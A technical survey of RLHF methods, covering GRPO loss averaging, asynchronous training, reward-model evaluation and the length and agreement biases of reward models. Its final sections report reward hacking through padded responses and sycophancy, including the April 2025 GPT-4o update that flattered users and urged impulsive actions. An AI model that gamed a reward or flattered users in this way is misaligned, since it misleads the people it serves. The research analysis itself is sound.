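GRPO, as DeepSeek defined it, averages the loss over the tokens in each response, then over the responses. If two responses each have an advantage of −0.82, but one has 50 tokens and the other 200, each token gets a weight of −0.0164 in the shorter response and −0.0041 in the longer one. Training therefore discourages the longer response less per token. Among responses with a positive advantage, it encourages the shorter ones more per token.

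In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this bias makes wrong answers grow longer during training. Their version, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by response length and by the standard deviation. In their tests, Dr. GRPO kept incorrect answers from growing steadily longer while preserving performance on reasoning tasks. They also found the division by length in every popular open-source PPO program they checked, though PPO's published objective does not include it. Lambert's example code for PPO and GRPO also averages by response.

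*DAPO* (2025) instead averages over all tokens in the batch. Every token has the same weight, so long responses have more influence on the update. Its developers had seen an unhealthy rise in the length and randomness of responses when they averaged by response.

These experiments rewarded correct answers rather than responses that people preferred. The arithmetic is the same for a learned reward, but a reward model may already favour long responses, so the formula alone is not enough to predict the combined effect. A paper that compares response lengths needs to report how it averaged the loss.

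### Stale responses

Generating long responses takes most of the time in a training step, and GPUs that finish early wait for the longest response. Asynchronous training removes this wait by letting some GPUs generate text while others update the policy. The policy then learns from responses that an earlier version generated. The training system in *DORA* (2026) limits the age of a response to K policy versions.

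According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), responses become stale because the policy changes both while they are being generated and while they wait to be used in training. In its tests, allowing older responses slowed early learning. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO lost considerable accuracy on reasoning tests when responses were 16 updates old, and collapsed at 32. Adjusting the gradients brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 53.7% accuracy at 16 updates, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training.

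The instability comes from importance weights, the ratios of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. As the policies diverge, a few responses get very large weights. If 99 responses have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, the update is about as noisy as one based on four equally weighted responses. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, lower the learning rate when this effective sample size is small. On a long tool-use task, their method matched synchronous training in 40% of the time.

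### Mismatched probabilities

Even a fresh response can come from a slightly different distribution than the one being trained. Developers usually generate text with fast inference software, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with separate training software. The two can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights, because they do the arithmetic in a different order or at a different precision. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference in a batch is small, but the difference for extreme tokens can reach 1.0, the largest possible.

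The usual correction multiplies each token's update by

w = min(probability in the training software / probability in the generating software, C),

where C is a cap. Suppose the generating software gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the training software gives it 0.3. The token appeared less often in the sample than it should have, so w = 1.5 makes up for this. If the probabilities were 0.05 and 0.3, the ratio would be 6, and a cap of 2 would stop that one token from dominating the update. The cap makes the correction slightly biased in exchange for much less noise. This weight is separate from PPO's ratio, which compares the policy before and after an update.

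A fixed cap treats likely and unlikely tokens unequally. A token that the generating software gave a probability of 0.9 has a ratio of at most 1/0.9, or 1.11, so a cap of 2 never affects it. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore limits the difference in log-odds instead, which makes the cap on the ratio tighter for more likely tokens. If the odds may at most double, the cap is 1.82 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 1.05 for one with 0.9. The paper also found that raising very small weights to a minimum value reduced accuracy on held-out problems.

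Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several, including matching the low-level arithmetic in both programs and using 16-bit floating point (FP16) instead of bfloat16, which rounds more coarsely. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the training software can send each token through the same parts that were used during generation.

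DPO does not need the correction because its loss does not use the generating model's probabilities. A stale or mismatched generator affects only which responses enter the pairs, which helps explain why Lanchantin and colleagues could refresh the generator so rarely.

### What developers have used

Developers have adopted methods from both families. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the strong open models trained with DPO, while Xu and colleagues say ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO and a reward model. DeepSeek used GRPO for its general-purpose model as well as for mathematics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the GRPO stage brought the model closer to human preferences and raised benchmark scores, especially where there were few supervised examples.

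Training can also combine a learned reward with rewards from a program that checks answers. Lanchantin and colleagues mixed user requests, scored by the reward model, with maths problems, scored by the program, in the same batches. Training on both rewards gave better average results across the two kinds of task than training on either alone. It also gave better results on open-ended requests than training with the reward model alone.

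## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

PPO, RLOO, GRPO and online DPO all need something to score the policy's responses. Developers can now download an open reward model instead of collecting comparisons, and they often choose one by its accuracy on a benchmark. That accuracy predicts quite well how a reward model will do in best-of-n sampling. It predicts PPO results much less well, and these also depend on the model the reward model was fine-tuned from and how much its scores vary across the policy's responses.

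### Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight open reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, starting from Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. They used the ordinary pairwise loss and concentrated on the data. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, most of them originally labelled by language models, and kept 26 million.

The first stage covered about 1 million comparisons in eight rounds. People checked some of them, using search engines, running code and consulting language models, but had to make the final choice themselves. A group of language models labelled the rest, with similar human-checked comparisons in the prompt as examples. To focus each round on the reward model's weak points, the program retrieved eight similar comparisons to label next for every human-checked one that the reward model got wrong. If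 the model had given the right answer a probability of 0.9, the program retrieved only one.

The second stage used no human labour. The researchers trained one reward model on the human-checked comparisons alone. They kept an original label if it matched the output of this model and of either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. In a later check, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels. Where both reward models had contradicted a label, people agreed with reversing it in 92% of cases. The researchers therefore trained one experimental model on the 14 million discarded comparisons as well, with their labels reversed.

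Fewer than 20 people together checked 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is less than half a percent of the final dataset. The next table shows how much their work mattered, using average benchmark scores from an early version of the project with 16 million comparisons.

| Treatment of the comparisons | Before round 1 | After round 8 |
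|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million comparisons without this filtering left the reward model no better than the one trained on the small initial set. With filtering, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 290,000 comparisons beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

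In a separate test, the benefit of human labels depended largely on how much help people had in checking the responses. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points. Notes on what a good response should contain increased the gain to 1.1 points, and search engines and other tools increased it to 3.2. The labellers of 2019 had little incentive to check responses properly.

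Liu and colleagues trained the final models for one pass over the data, about 2,500 updates, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10,240 comparisons per batch. Batches of 256 gave the same accuracy but took longer to converge. The larger batches saved about 35% of the training compute.

### RewardBench and its successor

*RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on prompts that each have one preferred and one rejected response, covering chat, reasoning and safety. By 2025 the best models scored above 90%. Liu and colleagues found that raising a score from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably improve results on other benchmarks. Of the top 20 models, 16 used the same base model or very similar training data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between the top models' RewardBench scores and the quality of the policies trained with them.

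*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from chatbot users, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. In every category except ties, a reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. The table includes the leading model in the paper, the 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge.

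| Category | Prompts | What the correct response does | Skywork 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | reaches the right answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | refuses or complies as appropriate | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | answers the question that the user asked | 98.4 | 80.5 |
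| Ties | 102 | is one of several equally good answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The ties category includes prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

Language-model judges with 72 and 70 billion parameters came next, scoring 82.1 and 80.5. Liu and colleagues report a score of 86.5 for their experimental model trained with reversed labels.

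Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The new format alone would lower scores, because a model must score the correct response above three incorrect ones. A model that scores it above each incorrect response 90% of the time, with independent errors, scores it above all three only 73% of the time.

Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models of their own. With the same comparisons, one that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, while one that started from the pretrained model scored 64.9. A second pass over the comparisons sometimes helped, contrary to the usual advice to stop after one. (The appendix table on this question has the wrong column headings. Its scores for following precise instructions appear under "Factuality", for example.)

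### Benchmark scores and trained policies

To test best-of-n sampling, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from the supervised 8B version of Tülu 3. The average quality of the chosen responses across seven tests correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. They used a fairly weak model to generate the responses because stronger models' responses differed too little in quality. RewardBench 2 may therefore be less informative for developers who sample from a strong model.

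They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests. The table shows six of the runs. The last two columns use different tests, so their scores can be compared only within each column.

| Reward model starts from | Comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 supervised | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
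| Tülu 3 supervised | Tülu, one pass | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 supervised | Tülu, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 supervised | Tülu, with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu 3 supervised | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very bad reward model ruins the policy, but above a modest level of accuracy, further improvement made no visible difference. Malik and colleagues tested nine reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, and all of them produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. They reported the best checkpoint from each run, which may have hidden later overoptimisation against the weaker reward models.

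The reward model in the last row had the highest benchmark score and the best result in best-of-n sampling, yet PPO with it barely improved the starting policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the policy. This mismatch exists within one model family, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 are both fine-tuned from the same pretrained Llama model. Reward models trained only on the Skywork comparisons also did worse, which the researchers attribute to the difference between the prompts in those comparisons and the ones used for PPO. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download the finished one.

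Liu and colleagues got good results across model families. The table shows average scores on four tests of open-ended requests after reinforcement learning with different reward models.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
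| Earlier Skywork, Gemma 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The Llama reward model was the best choice even for the Qwen policy, so a reward model and its policy do not always need to share an origin. The prompts came from the same pool as the reward models' comparisons, which may have helped. The four reward models rank in the same order as their policies when scored by their average on seven benchmarks, but not when scored by RewardBench alone. One reward model scored 93.1% on RewardBench but made the Llama policy worse.

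### The same ranking with a weaker gradient

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while policy gradient methods such as PPO and RLOO also use the gaps between them. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, the gradient is small and the policy learns slowly, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly. Razin and colleagues measure the gaps by reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt.

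Suppose a policy gives four responses a probability of 25% each, and two reward models both rank them correctly. If the policy is the simplest kind, with one adjustable logit per response, the gradient for each logit is the response's probability times its score minus the average score, or p × (score − average). The table shows the effect of one step with a learning rate of 1 and no KL penalty.

| Response | Wide scores | Narrow scores | Probability after a step, wide | Probability after a step, narrow |
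|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 | 38.2% | 26.3% |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 29.7% | 25.6% |
| C | −1 | −0.1 | 18.0% | 24.4% |
| D | −2 | −0.2 | 14.0% | 23.8% |

Best-of-n sampling would choose A with either model. With a KL penalty, the spread of the scores also affects the final policy. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 88% with the wide scores and 36% with the narrow ones.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. The variance is 2.5 for the wide scores and 0.025 for the narrow ones, so the minimum time is 4.6 times as long for the narrow model. The proof applies to policies that generate text token by token, but it assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples.

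They tested the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and RLOO, using a strong reward model as the true reward. One of the six reward models they compared ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were deliberately compressed. The true reward rose much more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. Six reward models, one of them artificial, are too few to establish the size of these correlations.

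Early in training, using some of the less accurate reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. High variance also does not make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment, a 2B reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested, and training on it produced the largest increase in its own score but not in the true reward.

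Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model can differ from one policy to another. This might explain why the Llama-based reward model failed with the Tülu policy, but Malik and colleagues did not report the variance.

### What normalising the rewards changes

Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so differences in units do not explain their results. If the narrow model differed from the wide model only in using smaller units, dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation would make the two identical. Even after such rescaling, a reward model can give the policy's responses nearly the same score if most of the spread in its scores comes from text the policy rarely writes.

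GRPO normalises scores separately for each prompt, which gives the two models in the example identical advantages but also enlarges errors. If each score contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, errors make up 1.6% of the variance in the wide scores and 62% in the narrow ones. After normalisation, both models produce updates of a similar size, but the narrow model's update is mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the smallest possible error in a normalised update is inversely proportional to the reward variance. All else being equal, that error would be 100 times as large for the narrow model.

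Experiments with learned rewards support this concern. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the rewards came from a Bradley–Terry model. Removing the division made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

By contrast, Ge (2026) proved in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that dividing rewards by their standard deviation for each prompt can speed up learning by adapting the step size to the prompt. On maths problems, this helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model once the reward variances of different prompts had diverged, but it had no statistically detectable benefit at 7 billion parameters. Answers to maths problems can be checked reliably, so these results don't establish whether normalization helps with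 noisy scores from a reward model.

Multiplying all rewards by a constant raises their variance, but it did not change the trends in preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, who suspect that the noise grew along with the signal. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the rewards to raise their variance before applying GRPO. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which would cancel out uniform scaling, so any benefit has to come from changing the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards.

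### Training on partial responses

A reward model's scores before the end-of-sequence (EOS) token are normally meaningless. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Alex Nikulkov of Meta trained those scores too, and tested the resulting model in PPO. His setup is a good example of current practice.

| Component | Choice |
|---|---|
| Starting model for policy and reward model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
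| Comparisons | Skywork's earlier set of 80,000, with 10% held out |
| Reward model training | TRL, one pass, batch size 32, learning rate 10⁻⁵ |
| Prompts | Dolci-Instruct-RL, from the open Olmo 3 project, with 10% held out |
| PPO software | verl |
| PPO batch size | 1,024, in mini-batches of 256 |
| Longest prompt and response | 1,024 tokens each |
| Passes over the prompts | 1 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (policy), 5 × 10⁻⁶ (value network) |
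| Discount factor and λ | 1.0 each |
| β | 0.001, applied in the loss |
| Scoring during training | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B), on 1,000 held-out prompts every 10 steps |
| Final judge | Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,000 held-out prompts, with both orders of the responses |

The paper's PPO table does not list the clipping range or the sampling temperature, so anyone repeating the runs would have to find or guess them.

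Nikulkov added two terms to the pairwise loss. The first is 0.01 times the sum of squared differences between each earlier score and the final one. The second is 0.1 times the sum of squared differences between neighbouring scores. If a three-token response has scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the sums are 0.80 and 0.32, so the two terms add 0.04 to the loss. Both terms treat the later score in each difference as fixed, so they pull only the earlier score towards the later one.

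Many responses can begin with the same words. The squared error is smallest when the model scores a shared beginning at the average final score of the responses that start with it. PPO's value network has to predict the same average, so a reward model trained this way can replace it.

The extra terms raised the Llama reward model's accuracy from 51.1% to 84.7% when it was given only the first half of each response. Its accuracy on complete responses barely changed (92.6% before and 92.5% after). In one example, the score drops sharply where a response listing the Fibonacci numbers has 10 instead of 8.

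These better intermediate scores let PPO use less memory and time but did not produce a better policy. Using one frozen network as both the reward model and the value network cut peak memory from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes and the time per step by 19%. Gemini preferred the new method's responses on 33.7% of prompts and the ordinary method's on 34.3%. The rest were ties or verdicts that changed with the order of the responses. However, the new method's policy in this comparison came from a version that trained a small set of extra weights for the value predictions, which saved the same amount of memory but no time. The only evidence that the faster, frozen version preserves quality comes from the scoring model.

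The scoring model, Skywork-Reward-V2, may also share weaknesses with the reward models it was used to check, because it was developed from the same set of 80,000 comparisons and started from the same Llama model.

Nikulkov also tried holding the policy fixed for the first 25 steps while training an ordinary value network. This did worse than training both from the start, because the policy learned nothing from those steps.

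### Choosing which pairs to label

The choice of comparisons affects both accuracy and reward variance. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs of the policy's own responses and another only on existing pairs of other models' responses. The first had twice the reward variance (0.63 against 0.31) and was more accurate on the policy's responses (66.0% against 58.7%), but less accurate on the existing pairs (63.0% against 76.2%).

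Generating responses is cheap compared with paying people to judge them. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore propose generating many responses to each prompt and labelling only the most informative pairs. They proved that, with n labels, the gap between a DPO-trained policy and the best possible one is governed by

trace(I × Σ⁻¹) / n.

The matrix I measures how strongly the policy's behaviour depends on each direction in which its parameters can change. Σ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction. A good choice of pairs puts more labels on the directions that affect behaviour more strongly.

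Suppose there are two directions, with importance 4 and 1, and each pair gives information about only one of them. If a share s of the labels goes to the first, the trace is 4/s + 1/(1 − s). An equal split gives 10. The best split puts two thirds of the labels on the first direction and gives 9, so it needs 10% fewer labels for the same result.

The exact criterion depends on the optimal policy, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues use the starting model instead and prove that this loses little if the two are close. In simulations, this version did nearly as well as one that used the optimal policy. Choosing the responses that the starting model was most likely to write did poorly.

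They also trained a 2.8B Pythia model on half of Anthropic's training comparisons. GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses more often when their method had selected the comparisons than when they were selected arbitrarily. This experiment used the dataset's existing responses, so it did not test generating a larger pool. A smaller experiment on film reviews tested this with eight responses per prompt and 175 labels, and the pairs selected by the method again gave better results. All these policies were trained with DPO, so it is still unknown whether the method improves a separate reward model used for PPO.

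### What a paper has to report

An accuracy figure means little unless the paper names the test set. Nikulkov's ordinary reward model, trained on the Skywork comparisons, was right on 92.6% of held-out Skywork pairs, 71.7% of pairs from UltraFeedback and 61.9% of pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Readers also need to know who or what labelled the test comparisons and how many responses each comparison contains. Random guessing is right 50% of the time on pairs, but only 25% of the time on the sets of four responses that make up most of RewardBench 2.

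Others can reproduce a reward model only if the paper states the exact starting model, including its stage of fine-tuning, and where the comparisons came from, how many there were and how they were filtered. "Llama 3.1 8B" could mean the pretrained or the instruction-tuned version, and reward models trained the same way from the two differed by 8 points on RewardBench 2.

If researchers use the reward model to train a policy, the paper should also report the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores on that policy's own responses to the training prompts. Readers can compare the variance between reward models only if the paper explains how the scores were normalised. The policy's results also depend on the source of the prompts, the value of β, whether the penalty is part of the reward or the loss, and whether the researchers report the last checkpoint or the best one. If they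 measure progress with another reward model, the paper should report that model's starting model and training comparisons, so that readers can judge how independent it is of the first.

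## Rewarding length and agreement: controlled tests and the GPT-4o update

A reward model can predict labellers' choices from a feature that is only correlated with quality, as copying was with accuracy in the 2019 summaries. Length and agreement with the user are harder to correct for, because longer answers sometimes contain more information and users are sometimes right.

Suppose the longer of two responses wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model's only input is which response is longer. The pairwise loss is lowest when the longer response scores log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 more than the shorter one. The reward model then gives the longer response a σ(0.405) = 0.6 probability of winning, which matches the data, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its average loss is 0.673, a little better than the 0.693 from giving each response a 50% chance.

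Suppose the reference model writes the long and the short response equally often. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the long response by exp(0.405/0.05), or about 3,300. It then writes the long response 99.97% of the time, even though labellers preferred the short one in 40% of comparisons.

If the score rises steadily with length, the policy can gain reward from length differences larger than any the labellers judged. Suppose the 60% came from pairs that differed by 50 tokens, so the reward model adds 0.405 for every 50 tokens. An answer with 500 extra tokens then gains 4.05 points and has a predicted win rate of 98%.

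### How much of PPO's gain is length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured this effect in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), using 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained with PPO on three sets of comparisons. The WebGPT comparisons came from human labellers, and the Stack Exchange comparisons came from votes on technical answers. For the RLCD comparisons, a language model wrote both replies and was prompted to make one of them worse.

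| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Longer response preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

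For the last row, the researchers sorted responses by length into groups spanning 20 tokens and measured how much PPO raised the reward within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length. The paper's text attributes 70% to 90% of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD to length, but its table gives 98% and 73% for the standard runs. WebGPT responses from before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length, so the researchers also tried a KL penalty three times as large, which kept responses shorter. The share of the gain not explained by length rose only to 15%. Length mattered less on Stack Exchange, probably because the supervised model's answers were already close to the length limit.

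The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one that ignored content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where the target length L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. A set of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models compared the results with the supervised model's responses. The average number of tokens is in brackets.

| Win rate against the supervised model | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
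|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 supervised responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

By this measure, the learned rewards were hardly more useful than counting tokens. The judges may favour length themselves, but that can't explain all of it, because on WebGPT and RLCD the policy trained on length with a KL penalty beat the longest of eight responses with shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

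They traced the problem to the reward models by tracking the models' predictions for each comparison over several passes of training. Most predictions remained uncertain. The confident ones mostly favoured the longer response, even when labellers had preferred the shorter one.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to look for its origin. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these judgements correctly predicted the labeller's choice for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter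 reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though its rank varied by analysis. Labellers also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can greatly enlarge a small preference. A 56% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, which at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of the favoured response by about 124.

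Optimising against the reward model used for Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. Anthropic had trained this model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. During reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to praise text that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But best-of-n sampling from another Claude model, with n up to 32, reduced the repetition of such mistakes and made answers depend less on the user's stated beliefs. The same reward model selected less sycophantic responses when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before each conversation.

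In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts stating 266 misconceptions and generated persuasive replies that agreed with them. The reward model preferred these replies to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but for the most difficult misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more choices from similar workers might not solve the problem.

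Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how the same kind of optimisation can either increase or reduce agreement. The optimal policy agrees more often than the reference model if the average of exp(r/β) is higher over the reference model's agreeing responses than over its correcting ones, and less often if it is lower. Suppose half of the reference model's responses agree with a false claim. The correcting responses all score 0.5, while 90% of the agreeing ones score 0 and 10% score 2. Agreeing responses have the lower average score, 0.2, and at β = 2 the optimal policy agrees slightly less often, 48% of the time. At β = 0.5 it agrees 70% of the time, because a smaller β gives the few high-scoring responses more weight.

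To see how common such rewards are, the researchers took prompts containing a user's error and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others.

Sycophancy also has sources other than comparisons. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open models at stages from pretraining to release. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but appeared in every model that had been trained further. The later stages included supervised fine-tuning, which uses no comparisons.

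### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

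OpenAI published two accounts. The first was *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), dates to 29 April. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and is more detailed.

According to the second account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The first account describes such feedback as a normal part of training, so probably only this particular signal was new, not the use of ratings.

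A thumbs-up rates one response rather than comparing two responses to the same prompt. Anything that would affect both responses equally, such as the user's mood or the difficulty of the question, cancels out in a comparison but not in a rating. The user giving the rating also wrote the prompt, and may believe a mistake it contains. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic rewards than using independent labellers, but they have not tested this. Neither OpenAI account explains how the company converted ratings into rewards or how much weight it gave them.

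Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's evaluation datasets, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was doing related research. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because its measures, like the reward, included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

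OpenAI established what it had changed, which tests it had run and when it withdrew the update, but it was more tentative about what caused the sycophancy. The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and data freshness. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have increased sycophancy. It believed that they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. In its first account, OpenAI had been more definite and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports a training run without the new user-feedback signal, which would have tested how much that signal contributed.

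OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B test results were good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let some users try updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and offer them more control over ChatGPT's personality.

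### Controlling for length in evaluation

A judge that prefers long responses can mistake extra length for improvement when evaluating a finished policy. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this with a logistic regression like the one Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, adding a term for the difficulty of each instruction. For example, if the log-odds of winning are 0.8 and length contributes 0.5 of that, removing the length term lowers the win rate from 69% to 57%.

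Before the correction, a GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The correction narrowed the gap, to 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses, from 0.94 to 0.98. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length still moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. The correction does not change the reward model, so a policy trained with that reward model can still learn to write longer responses.

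### Taking length out of the reward

The simplest remedy is to balance the comparisons so that longer responses win as often as shorter ones. When Singhal and colleagues did this on Stack Exchange, the average response length fell from 257 tokens to 148, and the simulated annotators preferred the new policy to the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

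Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. The pairwise loss applies to their sum, and an extra term is added to it:

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length.

Minimising this term pushes information about length into the second output, which the researchers discard before reinforcement learning. At similar response lengths, the resulting policies scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Raising the KL penalty also kept responses short but lowered their quality.

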